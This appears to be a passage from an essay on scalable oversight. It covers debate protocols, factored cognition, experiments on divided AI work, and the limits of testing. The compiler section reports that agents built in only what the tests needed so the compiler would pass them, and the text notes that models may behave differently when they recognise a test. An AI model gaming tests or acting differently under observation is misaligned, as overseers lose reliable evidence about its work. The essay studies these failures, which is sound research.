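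So Alice gets nothing for an error she can't locate herself. If she could locate it, she might beat Bob by choosing that subclaim. To deal with this, the proof lets Bob's strategy use anything Alice can work out, with not much more computation than she needs. The full rules also reward Alice, in every round, for noticing that Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't match his estimates for its subclaims.

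Now suppose the claim is true, Alice knows that all ten subclaims are true, and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. She says one of his estimates is too low and gains 0.1 every time. But if her argument needs 1,000 subclaims, Bob can give each a 99.9% chance and still insist that one is false. Alice then gains only 0.001, so Bob can deny a true claim and lose almost nothing.

The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can matter. Let ε be the largest probability of error in any subclaim. A division of a claim is ρ-stable if

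probability that the verdict on the claim changes ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε and every way in which the errors might occur together. A small ρ means that the argument is robust.

| What the claim needs | ρ |
|---|---|
| All ten subclaims are true | 10 |
| A majority of papers support it, and two thirds do | 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers support it, and 50 do | 50 |

The first row is the union bound for ten parts. In the second row, Bob can overturn the majority only by discrediting a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. He has to cast that much doubt on the average supporting paper, so Alice can easily catch him. In the third row, discrediting any one of the 50 papers is enough.

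The factor multiplies at each level of the argument. With three levels, developers would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful training signal in the second case, and 50³ = 125,000 in the third.

Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. If Alice's argument is false, Bob can beat it on average even when it is unstable, so when the protocol errs, it tends to reject good but unstable arguments rather than accept bad ones. That is the safer way to fail, but some true claims can't win even when both debaters know they are true.

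The theorem also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim she uses. The number of subclaims at each level has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with it. The proof uses a procedure to show that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody could run that procedure because it needs the right answers in advance. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

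*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a simpler protocol that covers the same stable problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims. If Bob shows that the division is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the subclaims at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine.

Suppose, for example, that an AI agent has written a social science paper, and one of its claims is true if most of the correct published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If no majority does, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error by checking one of these at random, and checking sixteen raises this to 99%, whether there are a hundred papers or a million. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim,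 Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules don't allow this argument.

With this protocol, honesty is the best strategy against any opponent on every individual question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements but no information about how they reach them. The difficulty with delicate arguments therefore isn't just a flaw in the rules tried so far.

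These results make premise 4 false for some large works and more plausible for others. A few random checks are enough for a work of any size if its conclusion has much more evidence than it needs and a person can judge each piece. If every step must be right but the steps are exact, Lean can check them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two, with machine-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. That leaves arguments with many necessary steps that each take human judgement. A case for an AI's safety could easily be such an argument, if it needs the honesty test to be valid, the results to carry over to a stronger model, and the model not to have recognised the test. And if every paper in a random sample rests on a mistaken assumption that the judge shares, the judge will approve them all.

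### Transistors, chip factories and Linux

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects more generally to dividing things into small pieces. Wentworth understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for the processor, and how to program and train a neural network. These are all the pieces of a neural network and all the connections between them, yet Wentworth doesn't understand what happens inside a trained one. Interpretability therefore doesn't compose, meaning that people can join parts they understand, in ways they understand, and produce a whole they don't understand.

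Wentworth also argues that a system built from mere tools need not be a mere tool. A transistor pursues no goals, but if it is possible to build an AI agent at all, it is possible to build one from transistors. It is less clear whether alignment, meaning roughly that a system tries to do what people want, carries over from the parts to the whole. A group of very capable aligned agents might foresee how the group would behave and adjust their own actions. Ordinary people in a large organization can't see the whole well enough to do that, and the people in HCH would see even less of it. Wentworth compares dividing a problem among easily supervised helpers to watching every logic gate in a computer. Confirming that each gate works properly would do almost nothing to stop the computer from running a malicious program.

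Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition already accept that understandable pieces don't *necessarily* make an understandable whole. They claim that people can choose to combine the pieces in ways that keep the whole understandable. Chip factories have billions of components and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, but people understand both well enough to build and repair them. Vendrov considers this more an engineering problem than a research problem, but sees a danger that systems nobody understands may be much easier to build than equally powerful ones that people can understand.

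Wentworth's example shows that a whole isn't necessarily understandable just because its parts and connections are. It strongly supports premise 3, and it involves a property that nobody knows how to write into a contract. It doesn't establish premise 4, because nobody arranged the inside of the network to be understood. Engineers wrote the training program, and training then set the network's billions of numbers.

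Checking logic gates is also a poor way to divide the question, because "Does this gate work?" isn't part of "Does this program steal passwords?" A debate would start from the question about passwords, and Bob would point to the function that reads them, then to the line that sends them away. He can do this because programs have functions and lines that people can discuss. If a trained network has no such intermediate pieces, an argument from its smallest parts to its behaviour would have billions of steps, and perhaps neither debater would know which ones mattered. Those would be ideal conditions for an obfuscated argument. Wentworth's example is therefore better evidence that a divided judgement is likely to fail in such cases than that it must fail everywhere.

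Vendrov's examples show that very large wholes can be understandable, so size alone doesn't make premise 4 true. They don't show that people could make any whole understandable, or that understanding a system well enough to repair it guarantees its safety. People also trust Linux partly because it has run on a vast number of machines for decades, which has nothing to do with dividing a judgement. Most importantly, somebody had to choose the structure of Linux and defend it against thousands of convenient shortcuts. The coding agents in SlopCodeBench mostly didn't do this when told only to meet a specification, and a debater explaining their tangled code to a judge will have fewer useful pieces to point to.

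## Experiments on divided work

Debate and amplification both rely on people or models who see only a small part of a problem. Researchers have tried dividing work in this way, first among people and later among language models. The results depended largely on how much each worker needed to know about the rest of the problem.

### Programs written in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018, the research organisation Ought had volunteer programmers work on puzzles in relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a set of notes and a program, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

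The players spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Many of the unsolved puzzles had therefore received no more time than one person might have needed to solve them alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for players who had not practiced working in a relay.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours if they all used their full turns. One line of their program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Project Euler can reject a wrong answer instantly, but it can't show which line caused the error. To find the line, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was hard in a ten-minute turn.

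One participant recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes using the whole turn to read them. This player made the most progress when someone had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But the relay limited each person's time without forcing players to divide the problem, as Ought (2018) explained in a progress update. It therefore tested how well people take over unfinished work more than how well they divide it.

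### Arguments judged one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought then tried dividing the evaluation of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

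Ought tested the method on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the arguments, and with cut-offs that Ought chose afterwards to keep false claims out, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. With a different cut-off, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The results were sensitive to the cut-off because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

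Some true claims were probably rejected because every step had to pass. The average argument had 4.2 steps. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in five, and their errors are independent, only about 39% of sound arguments of that length will pass (0.8^4.2 ≈ 0.39).

One of the false claims that got through was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Someone who read the whole review would learn that they were immature adults, since one of them, for example, had finished college. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit enough of them into a 200-character quotation. In eight of the nine cases, judges also overlooked that key evidence was missing. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and missing evidence can't be quoted.

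Better rules could fix that last problem, and Ought proposed letting the second expert object in words. The scattered clues are harder to deal with. Bowkis and colleagues note that dividing a judgement is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but here some pieces were harder. Anyone can read a film review in a few minutes, but without reading it, a judge can't easily tell whether a quotation is misleading.

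### Summaries of whole books

A novel takes much longer to read, so there is more to gain from dividing it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books far too long for it to process at once. A simple program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary remained. At each stage the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from earlier in the book.

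People trained the model by writing summaries of individual pieces and choosing the better of two summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that piece, which might itself be a set of summaries. Feedback from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries also sometimes received these scores, but the model's average was far below the human average. The model's summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than its work on any of the separate pieces. This didn't surprise Wu and colleagues, because errors from every level end up in the final summary.

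The summaries also had problems that did not come from errors accumulating within pieces. They often read like lists of events. The highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir from one version of the model introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves straight on to US policy in the Middle East. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

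Wu and colleagues also describe a more troubling case, in which love or resentment builds up through small details across a whole book. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary can miss one of the book's main themes even if every chapter summary is good. A person who compares each summary with the text it directly summarizes will find nothing wrong. This is an example of premise 3, although the task was not meant to demonstrate it.

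Feedback on the final summaries could in theory have improved them, but training at the higher levels was difficult. A model trained only on the first part of each book's tree of summaries did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. Wu and colleagues thought choosing the divisions more intelligently might help with some of this, but not with clues spread thinly over an entire book. Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer needs dividing, but the difficulty still applies to anything too large to take in at once.

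### A million moves without an error

The most successful division of work was on a children's puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had reliably managed five or six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed all the moves for 20 disks with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model for its time.

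The researchers had the model produce only one move per call. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the answers are independent and p is above ½, the vote picks the right move with probability

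p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a task with s moves, the probability that every vote is right is therefore

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

With p = 0.999, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead k | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

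Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (k = 3). Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. Short steps also matter, because if one call made 1,000 moves and got each right with probability 0.99, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the votes would almost never include two correct answers.

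The errors weren't completely independent. A few moves were much harder for the model than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong, so the system discarded them and had the model answer again. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without a measure like this, a single move that the model usually gets wrong could ruin the whole run, because more votes would only confirm the mistake.

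The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well. The prompt contained a known procedure for solving it. Even after a million moves, the next call needs to know only the current position of the 20 disks, which fits in a short list, but in the relay ten pages of notes sometimes weren't enough. Each position has one correct next move, so the votes can match exactly. If every move is right, the final position must be right too, so correctness is compositional here and premise 3 doesn't apply.

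A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it anyway to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, models also proposed the divisions and voted on them, with promising results. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide so finely, or that would take too much computing to divide.

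### Teams of agents

Most work has no ready-made procedure, and developers often give it to several agents in the hope that they will divide it sensibly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using one agent. Its first version, by researchers from Google and MIT, tested 180 combinations of model and team design on four benchmarks, and the current version covers 260 on six. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, the agents discussed it among themselves, or both.

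| Benchmark | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The largest gain, 81% in relative terms, came in financial analysis. One agent could study news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations, and none needed the others' results to begin. A coordinator then combined their findings.

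In the Minecraft tasks, every team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a grid and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. Later steps in these tasks depend on earlier ones, so agents could do little useful work at the same time.

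The comparison puts teams at some disadvantage. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total budget of text as the single agent, and teams used much of theirs on messages. A company that allows a larger budget might lose less by using teams. But the table also favors teams, because it shows the best of four designs for each benchmark, and a developer has to choose one in advance. On average across all the designs and benchmarks, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

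Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks in their own data are an exception, and the rule concerns how much room there is for improvement, not how well a task divides. The Minecraft and financial tasks scored nearly the same on the study's measure of complexity, but teams did far worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks and far better on the financial ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to whether the work splits into parallel parts.

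Software tasks are often less separable than they appear. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two agents one feature each to add to the same codebase. The features are compatible, but both require changes to overlapping or interdependent code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about half as often as one agent that built both features. The agents didn't have to divide the work themselves and could talk to each other, so the extra failures came from fitting the two changes together.

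Communication between agents doesn't reliably make up for the context each one lacks. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent holds part of the data needed for a calculation. The agents found suitable ways to exchange messages but often failed to work out the correct result from what they exchanged. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) cites a similar finding from the HiddenBench benchmark, where groups whose members each had some of the facts did much worse than one agent with all of them. These tests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may coordinate better. But newer models can also do more of the work alone, which raises the standard a team has to beat.

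### Debates about answers the judge can't easily check

All these tasks except the book summaries have answers that somebody can mark. The main recent experiments on judgements that are harder to mark concern debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements in three short turns, and the people chose again.

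Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the judges in the debates began below 50% and would have gained almost nine points by answering at random. Random answers would not have helped the judges with a single adviser, who began slightly above 50%. An accuracy of 57.6% is also low for a question with two possible answers.

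Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain the drop. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments, which also had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but not consistently when the judge had the same information. Debaters may therefore be better at finding the relevant passage for a judge than at helping the judge reason about it.

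*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, adding 7 to 16 points to a score that counts both wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the objections without testing them.

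Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent criticism. This is useful because a single criticism takes less work than a debate, but it also means that the experiment gives little support to the idea of narrowing a large dispute through many rounds. The experiment also used only problems whose answers a program could mark. Elasky and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether the same conditions matter for less clear-cut work, such as designing experiments.

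### Which tasks divided well

The clearest predictor of success was whether somebody already knew how to divide the work or the division followed naturally from the task. The Hanoi prompts included a division, and the financial questions suggested one. In Minecraft, the agents had to invent jobs for one another, and in the relay, most players continued from whatever earlier players had left.

Knowing how to divide the work wasn't enough when the workers had to share a lot of context. The two agents in CooperBench had clearly separate features, and the sections of a novel are easy to mark out, but some of what each worker needed to know was in someone else's piece. The best measure of this dependence may be how much text a worker needs to do one piece as well as someone who has seen everything. A few lines are enough for a move in the Towers of Hanoi, but the film review task sometimes required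 most of the review.

Divided work also went better when the combined result was easy to check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the teams whose answers a program simply joined did worst on five of the six benchmarks. Checking the final answer also lets a team try again if it has failed. In the relay, however, Project Euler could reject an answer, but the players still had to find the faulty line. For the book summaries, the only good check was to have someone read the book, which was the work that dividing the task was supposed to save.

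Nobody has varied these three features one at a time, and the experiments differ in many other ways, so the features are only a guide to where dividing work is likely to fail. They suggest particular caution when the task is to judge whether a new AI model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues raise the narrower question of how much tests on deliberately flawed models reveal about the new one, but even answering that may take much of the same knowledge.

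## Testing the finished whole

A team that can't safely divide a judgement can try judging the whole product instead, by building it, running it and seeing whether it works. This end-to-end test covers the joins as well as the parts, including joins nobody thought about, so it could catch faults like the online shop's double charge. If such tests could settle everything that matters about a large work, premise 4 would be false.

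### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project from February 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C. Carlini set the goal and a few features of the design. The agents chose their own tasks and claimed each one by writing a small file so that no other agent would take it. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

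The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites for C compilers. It could also build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

Carlini put the most effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents working on their own will solve whatever problem the tests define. At first, hundreds of tests failed for different reasons, so the agents divided the work by each picking a failing test. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

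This stopped working with Linux, because the only test was whether the whole kernel ran. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. As with Project Euler in Ought's relay, the test showed that something was wrong but not where.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler that already built Linux correctly. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. Suppose there are 1,000 files and the agents' compiler gets one of them wrong. If it compiles 100 files and the kernel works, the fault isn't in those 100. If the kernel fails, an agent can hand half of the 100 back to GCC and try again, and about seven rounds of halving will isolate the file. Agents with different random selections can work on different bugs at the same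 time.

Even after the new compiler could handle every file this way, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Carlini doesn't give an example, but suppose a function in file A passes a one-byte value to file B in a slot with room for eight bytes. The new compiler's version of A leaves junk in the other seven bytes, and its version of B assumes they are zero. GCC's version of A clears those bytes, and its version of B ignores them. Either file compiled by the new compiler therefore works when GCC compiles the other, and the kernel fails only when the new compiler compiles both.

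Random selections rarely expose such a fault. If the new compiler gets a tenth of the files, it has a 10% chance of getting any particular file but only about a 1% chance of getting both members of a pair. Carlini had to search for the pairs with delta debugging, a method that shrinks a failing combination until nothing more can be removed. The pairs are interaction failures and support premise 3, but they count against premise 4 because a test of the whole kernel revealed them and a mechanical search located them.

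### What the compiler's tests let through

The headline results don't show the finished compiler's limits, and someone who only checked whether Linux started would have missed most of them. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the compiler's code for that stage took up over 60 kilobytes. Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. The compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs the compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations off. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried and failed to fix several of the other limits.

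Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, read the compiler's source code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) compares it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and calls that remarkable. The architecture was orderly, well documented and close to LLVM's. Lattner saw nothing new in the design, but the agents could evidently follow a good existing one.

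But several choices in the compiler's design seemed intended to pass tests. The most serious, according to gu-log's *Swift Creator Chris Lattner Reviews Claude's C Compiler* (2026), concerns header files, which tell a C program what functions the system offers. Whatever its tests needed was built into the compiler, which didn't read the system's real header files. Lattner concluded that it wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite, and thought the public list of reported bugs confirmed this.

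The 99% pass rate and Lattner's verdict are compatible. A test suite fairly represents what a program can do only if nobody has shaped the program to fit the suite, and the agents spent two weeks shaping theirs to fit. New C programs would have exposed the built-in headers without anyone reading the code. An expert who read the code found the cause and could predict the failures from it.

### Programs that come with an answer key

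For most software, someone has to work out the correct result of every test. Carlini could get the correct results from GCC instead. With a reference program like this, a tester can run any input through both programs and compare the outputs, so only computing power limits the number of tests. Nobody has to write a specification, but any mistakes in the reference become part of the standard.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whole programs. An agent receives one of 200 finished programs with its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. In May 2026 the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

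By August the results were much better. Luan (2026), in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, reports on 24 of the hardest tasks. Luan works for Factory, a company that sells coding agents. One task was to rebuild gdal, a tool for processing maps and satellite images. A single agent wrote 17,000 lines and decided it had finished, but its program reproduced 36% of the tested behaviour. The agent had tested what it built, but most of gdal's commands were missing, and no test of the existing pieces could reveal that.

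Factory then split the job among three copies of the same model. Before any coding began, a validator explored the original gdal and wrote hundreds of test cases. For each case, it compared both programs' printed output, error messages, exit code and every file they changed, byte for byte. An implementer wrote the new program without seeing the cases. A coordinator told the implementer only which areas were weak, such as the commands for drawing contour lines. Luan's reason for hiding the cases is that an implementer who sees a sample of the tests will work toward passing that sample, which is roughly what had happened with the C compiler. The rebuilt gdal grew to 115,000 lines and passed 90% of the benchmark's hidden tests, which no copy had seen.

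| Model | Median score, one agent | Median score, with a validator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Opus on six tasks) | 56.7% | 89.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 66.2% |

Each score comes from one run, and not every task improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on lnav, a tool for reading log files, fell from 43% to 21%. The team of three also used 14 times as much computing on gdal. Luan replies that the single agents stopped by choice, so a larger budget would not have helped them. But nobody told a single agent to continue, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an independent standard from the effect of more work.

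It is still good evidence against premise 4 in cases where a reference exists, because an AI built a useful check on the whole without human help. Anyone can compare the two versions of gdal on a given command, but the check remains a sample because nobody can try every combination of commands, settings and files.

### Video games rebuilt byte for byte

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games can check their work without sampling. Working from the finished game, they write new source code to replace the original, which the publisher never released. In a "matching" decompilation, the original compiler must turn the new code into exactly the bytes the publisher shipped. If every byte matches, the result is the original game, so it can't behave differently on any input, tested or not.

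TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that decompilation gives agents a pass-or-fail check they can repeat for hours without supervision. In autumn 2026, projects to rebuild GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo passed major milestones. AI deserves only part of the credit, because many of these projects built on five or six years of volunteers' work and the tools had also improved.

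The check also cannot verify a port, a version adapted to another machine, when that machine has a different processor. Such a port needs different bytes, so its makers have to go back to playing the game and looking for faults. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where volunteers shared decompilation projects, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator complaining that opportunists raced to release "half-baked, barely-functional" ports.

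Source code can compile to the right bytes and still be poorly written. Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games and wants the code to look like something a developer of that period would plausibly have written. Matching the bytes is the strongest end-to-end test available, and it fully establishes a program's behaviour, but the architecture of the source code can still vary, as it did between Parnas's two indexing programs.

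### Larger systems built in 2026

Some of the largest AI-written systems are also rebuilds. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how agents translated it into Rust in about two days, with two critical reviews of every change. None of the Rust code compiled at that point, and the agents spent about 12 more hours fixing about 1,600 errors.

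Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, so the same tests applied to both versions. Willison (2026) quotes the project's lead on how anyone could responsibly accept a change of more than a million lines. The lead's answer begins with that test suite, which makes a million separate comparisons.

In October 2026 a programmer set Claude to work on a web browser, and the code soon reached about 400,000 lines, with another 500,000 lines of tests. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) explains that the agent writes test pages, observes how the established browser Chromium displays them, and copies the behaviour. On one BBC page, all 2,745 elements appear within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Rašić can't read Rust, the language the browser is written in, and has never looked at the code, but uses the browser to read websites. It often fails on complicated web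 applications.

The comparison with Chromium is probably enough for that use. But a browser also runs code from strangers, and one that matches Chromium's page layout to within two pixels could still let a malicious site take control of the computer. Chromium can't serve as a reference for handling attacks that nobody has invented yet.

New products have no older version to copy. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports that agents wrote all the code for ChatGPT's advertising product. OpenAI's engineers relied on several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents, and batch reviews of changes. People still had to decide what the product should do before they could test whether it did.

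Tests are weakest when the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Suiche (2026) describes a small Windows-like kernel written by the model Fable 5. It started up in an emulator and passed all its own tests, but couldn't yet run any outside program. The faults most likely to ruin a kernel depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks run, and a test may never produce the order that triggers them. Fable 5 recommended a tool that tries every possible order. Over the next eight days, another model extended the kernel until it ran a few unmodified Microsoft programs, which is a better test because no AI wrote those programs to suit the kernel. Suiche still expects trust in such a kernel to take years.

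### Why rare failures escape testing

However good the tests are, there is a limit to what a run of successes can establish. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it survives n hours of testing without failing is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some value, a tester needs that probability to have dropped to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

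After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once per 1,000 hours. Stricter limits on the failure rate take proportionally longer to verify.

| Required failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
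| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Life-critical systems such as flight controls may have to meet the standard in the last row. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that no practical amount of testing can confirm that software meets such a standard. The paper also examines three ways around the problem.

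The first is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had fixed one bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they had fixed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but waiting for the last of those bugs to appear would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But the claim that failures are independent needs evidence too. Two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed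 together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as AI reviewers also do.

The third works for some systems. Flight controls process about ten inputs a second. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could show the required reliability in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer than this to test, and that somebody must also decide whether each answer is right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

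Software can be more reliable than testing can show. The rebuilt zlib library, for example, has a proof, so it doesn't need 340,000 years of trials. Most software also only has to meet a much lower standard. An online shop that can tolerate one failure in a thousand hours can test for that before it opens.

The 3/n rule assumes that the hours of testing resemble the hours of use. Repeating Mars Polar Lander's tests with the wrongly wired sensors would only have added misleading successes, and the update behind the Microsoft 365 outage ran for months before it met a load that triggered the outage. A new version also needs its own hours of testing, because a small change can introduce a new fault. If an AI model can tell when people are testing it, its good behaviour in tests may not represent how it behaves elsewhere.

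More hours of testing don't help with properties the test doesn't measure, such as how easy the agents' code in SlopCodeBench is to change. A million more trivia questions wouldn't reveal whether a model is honest during long tasks.

### Releasing in stages

Developers often deal with faults that tests miss by releasing a new version to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. According to devtake, Bun's developers released the Rust version first to people who had chosen to receive early "canary" builds.

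The 3/n rule shows why staged release works. Suppose a fault strikes once in every 10,000 days of use. A thousand early users produce 30,000 days of use in a month, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will encounter the fault, and on average about three will. If the developers released the version to ten million people at once, about a thousand would encounter the fault on the first day. For a rarer fault, the first stage has to last longer, but the expected number of victims is still about three. Staged release therefore limits how many failures occur before somebody notices, but not how bad each one is.

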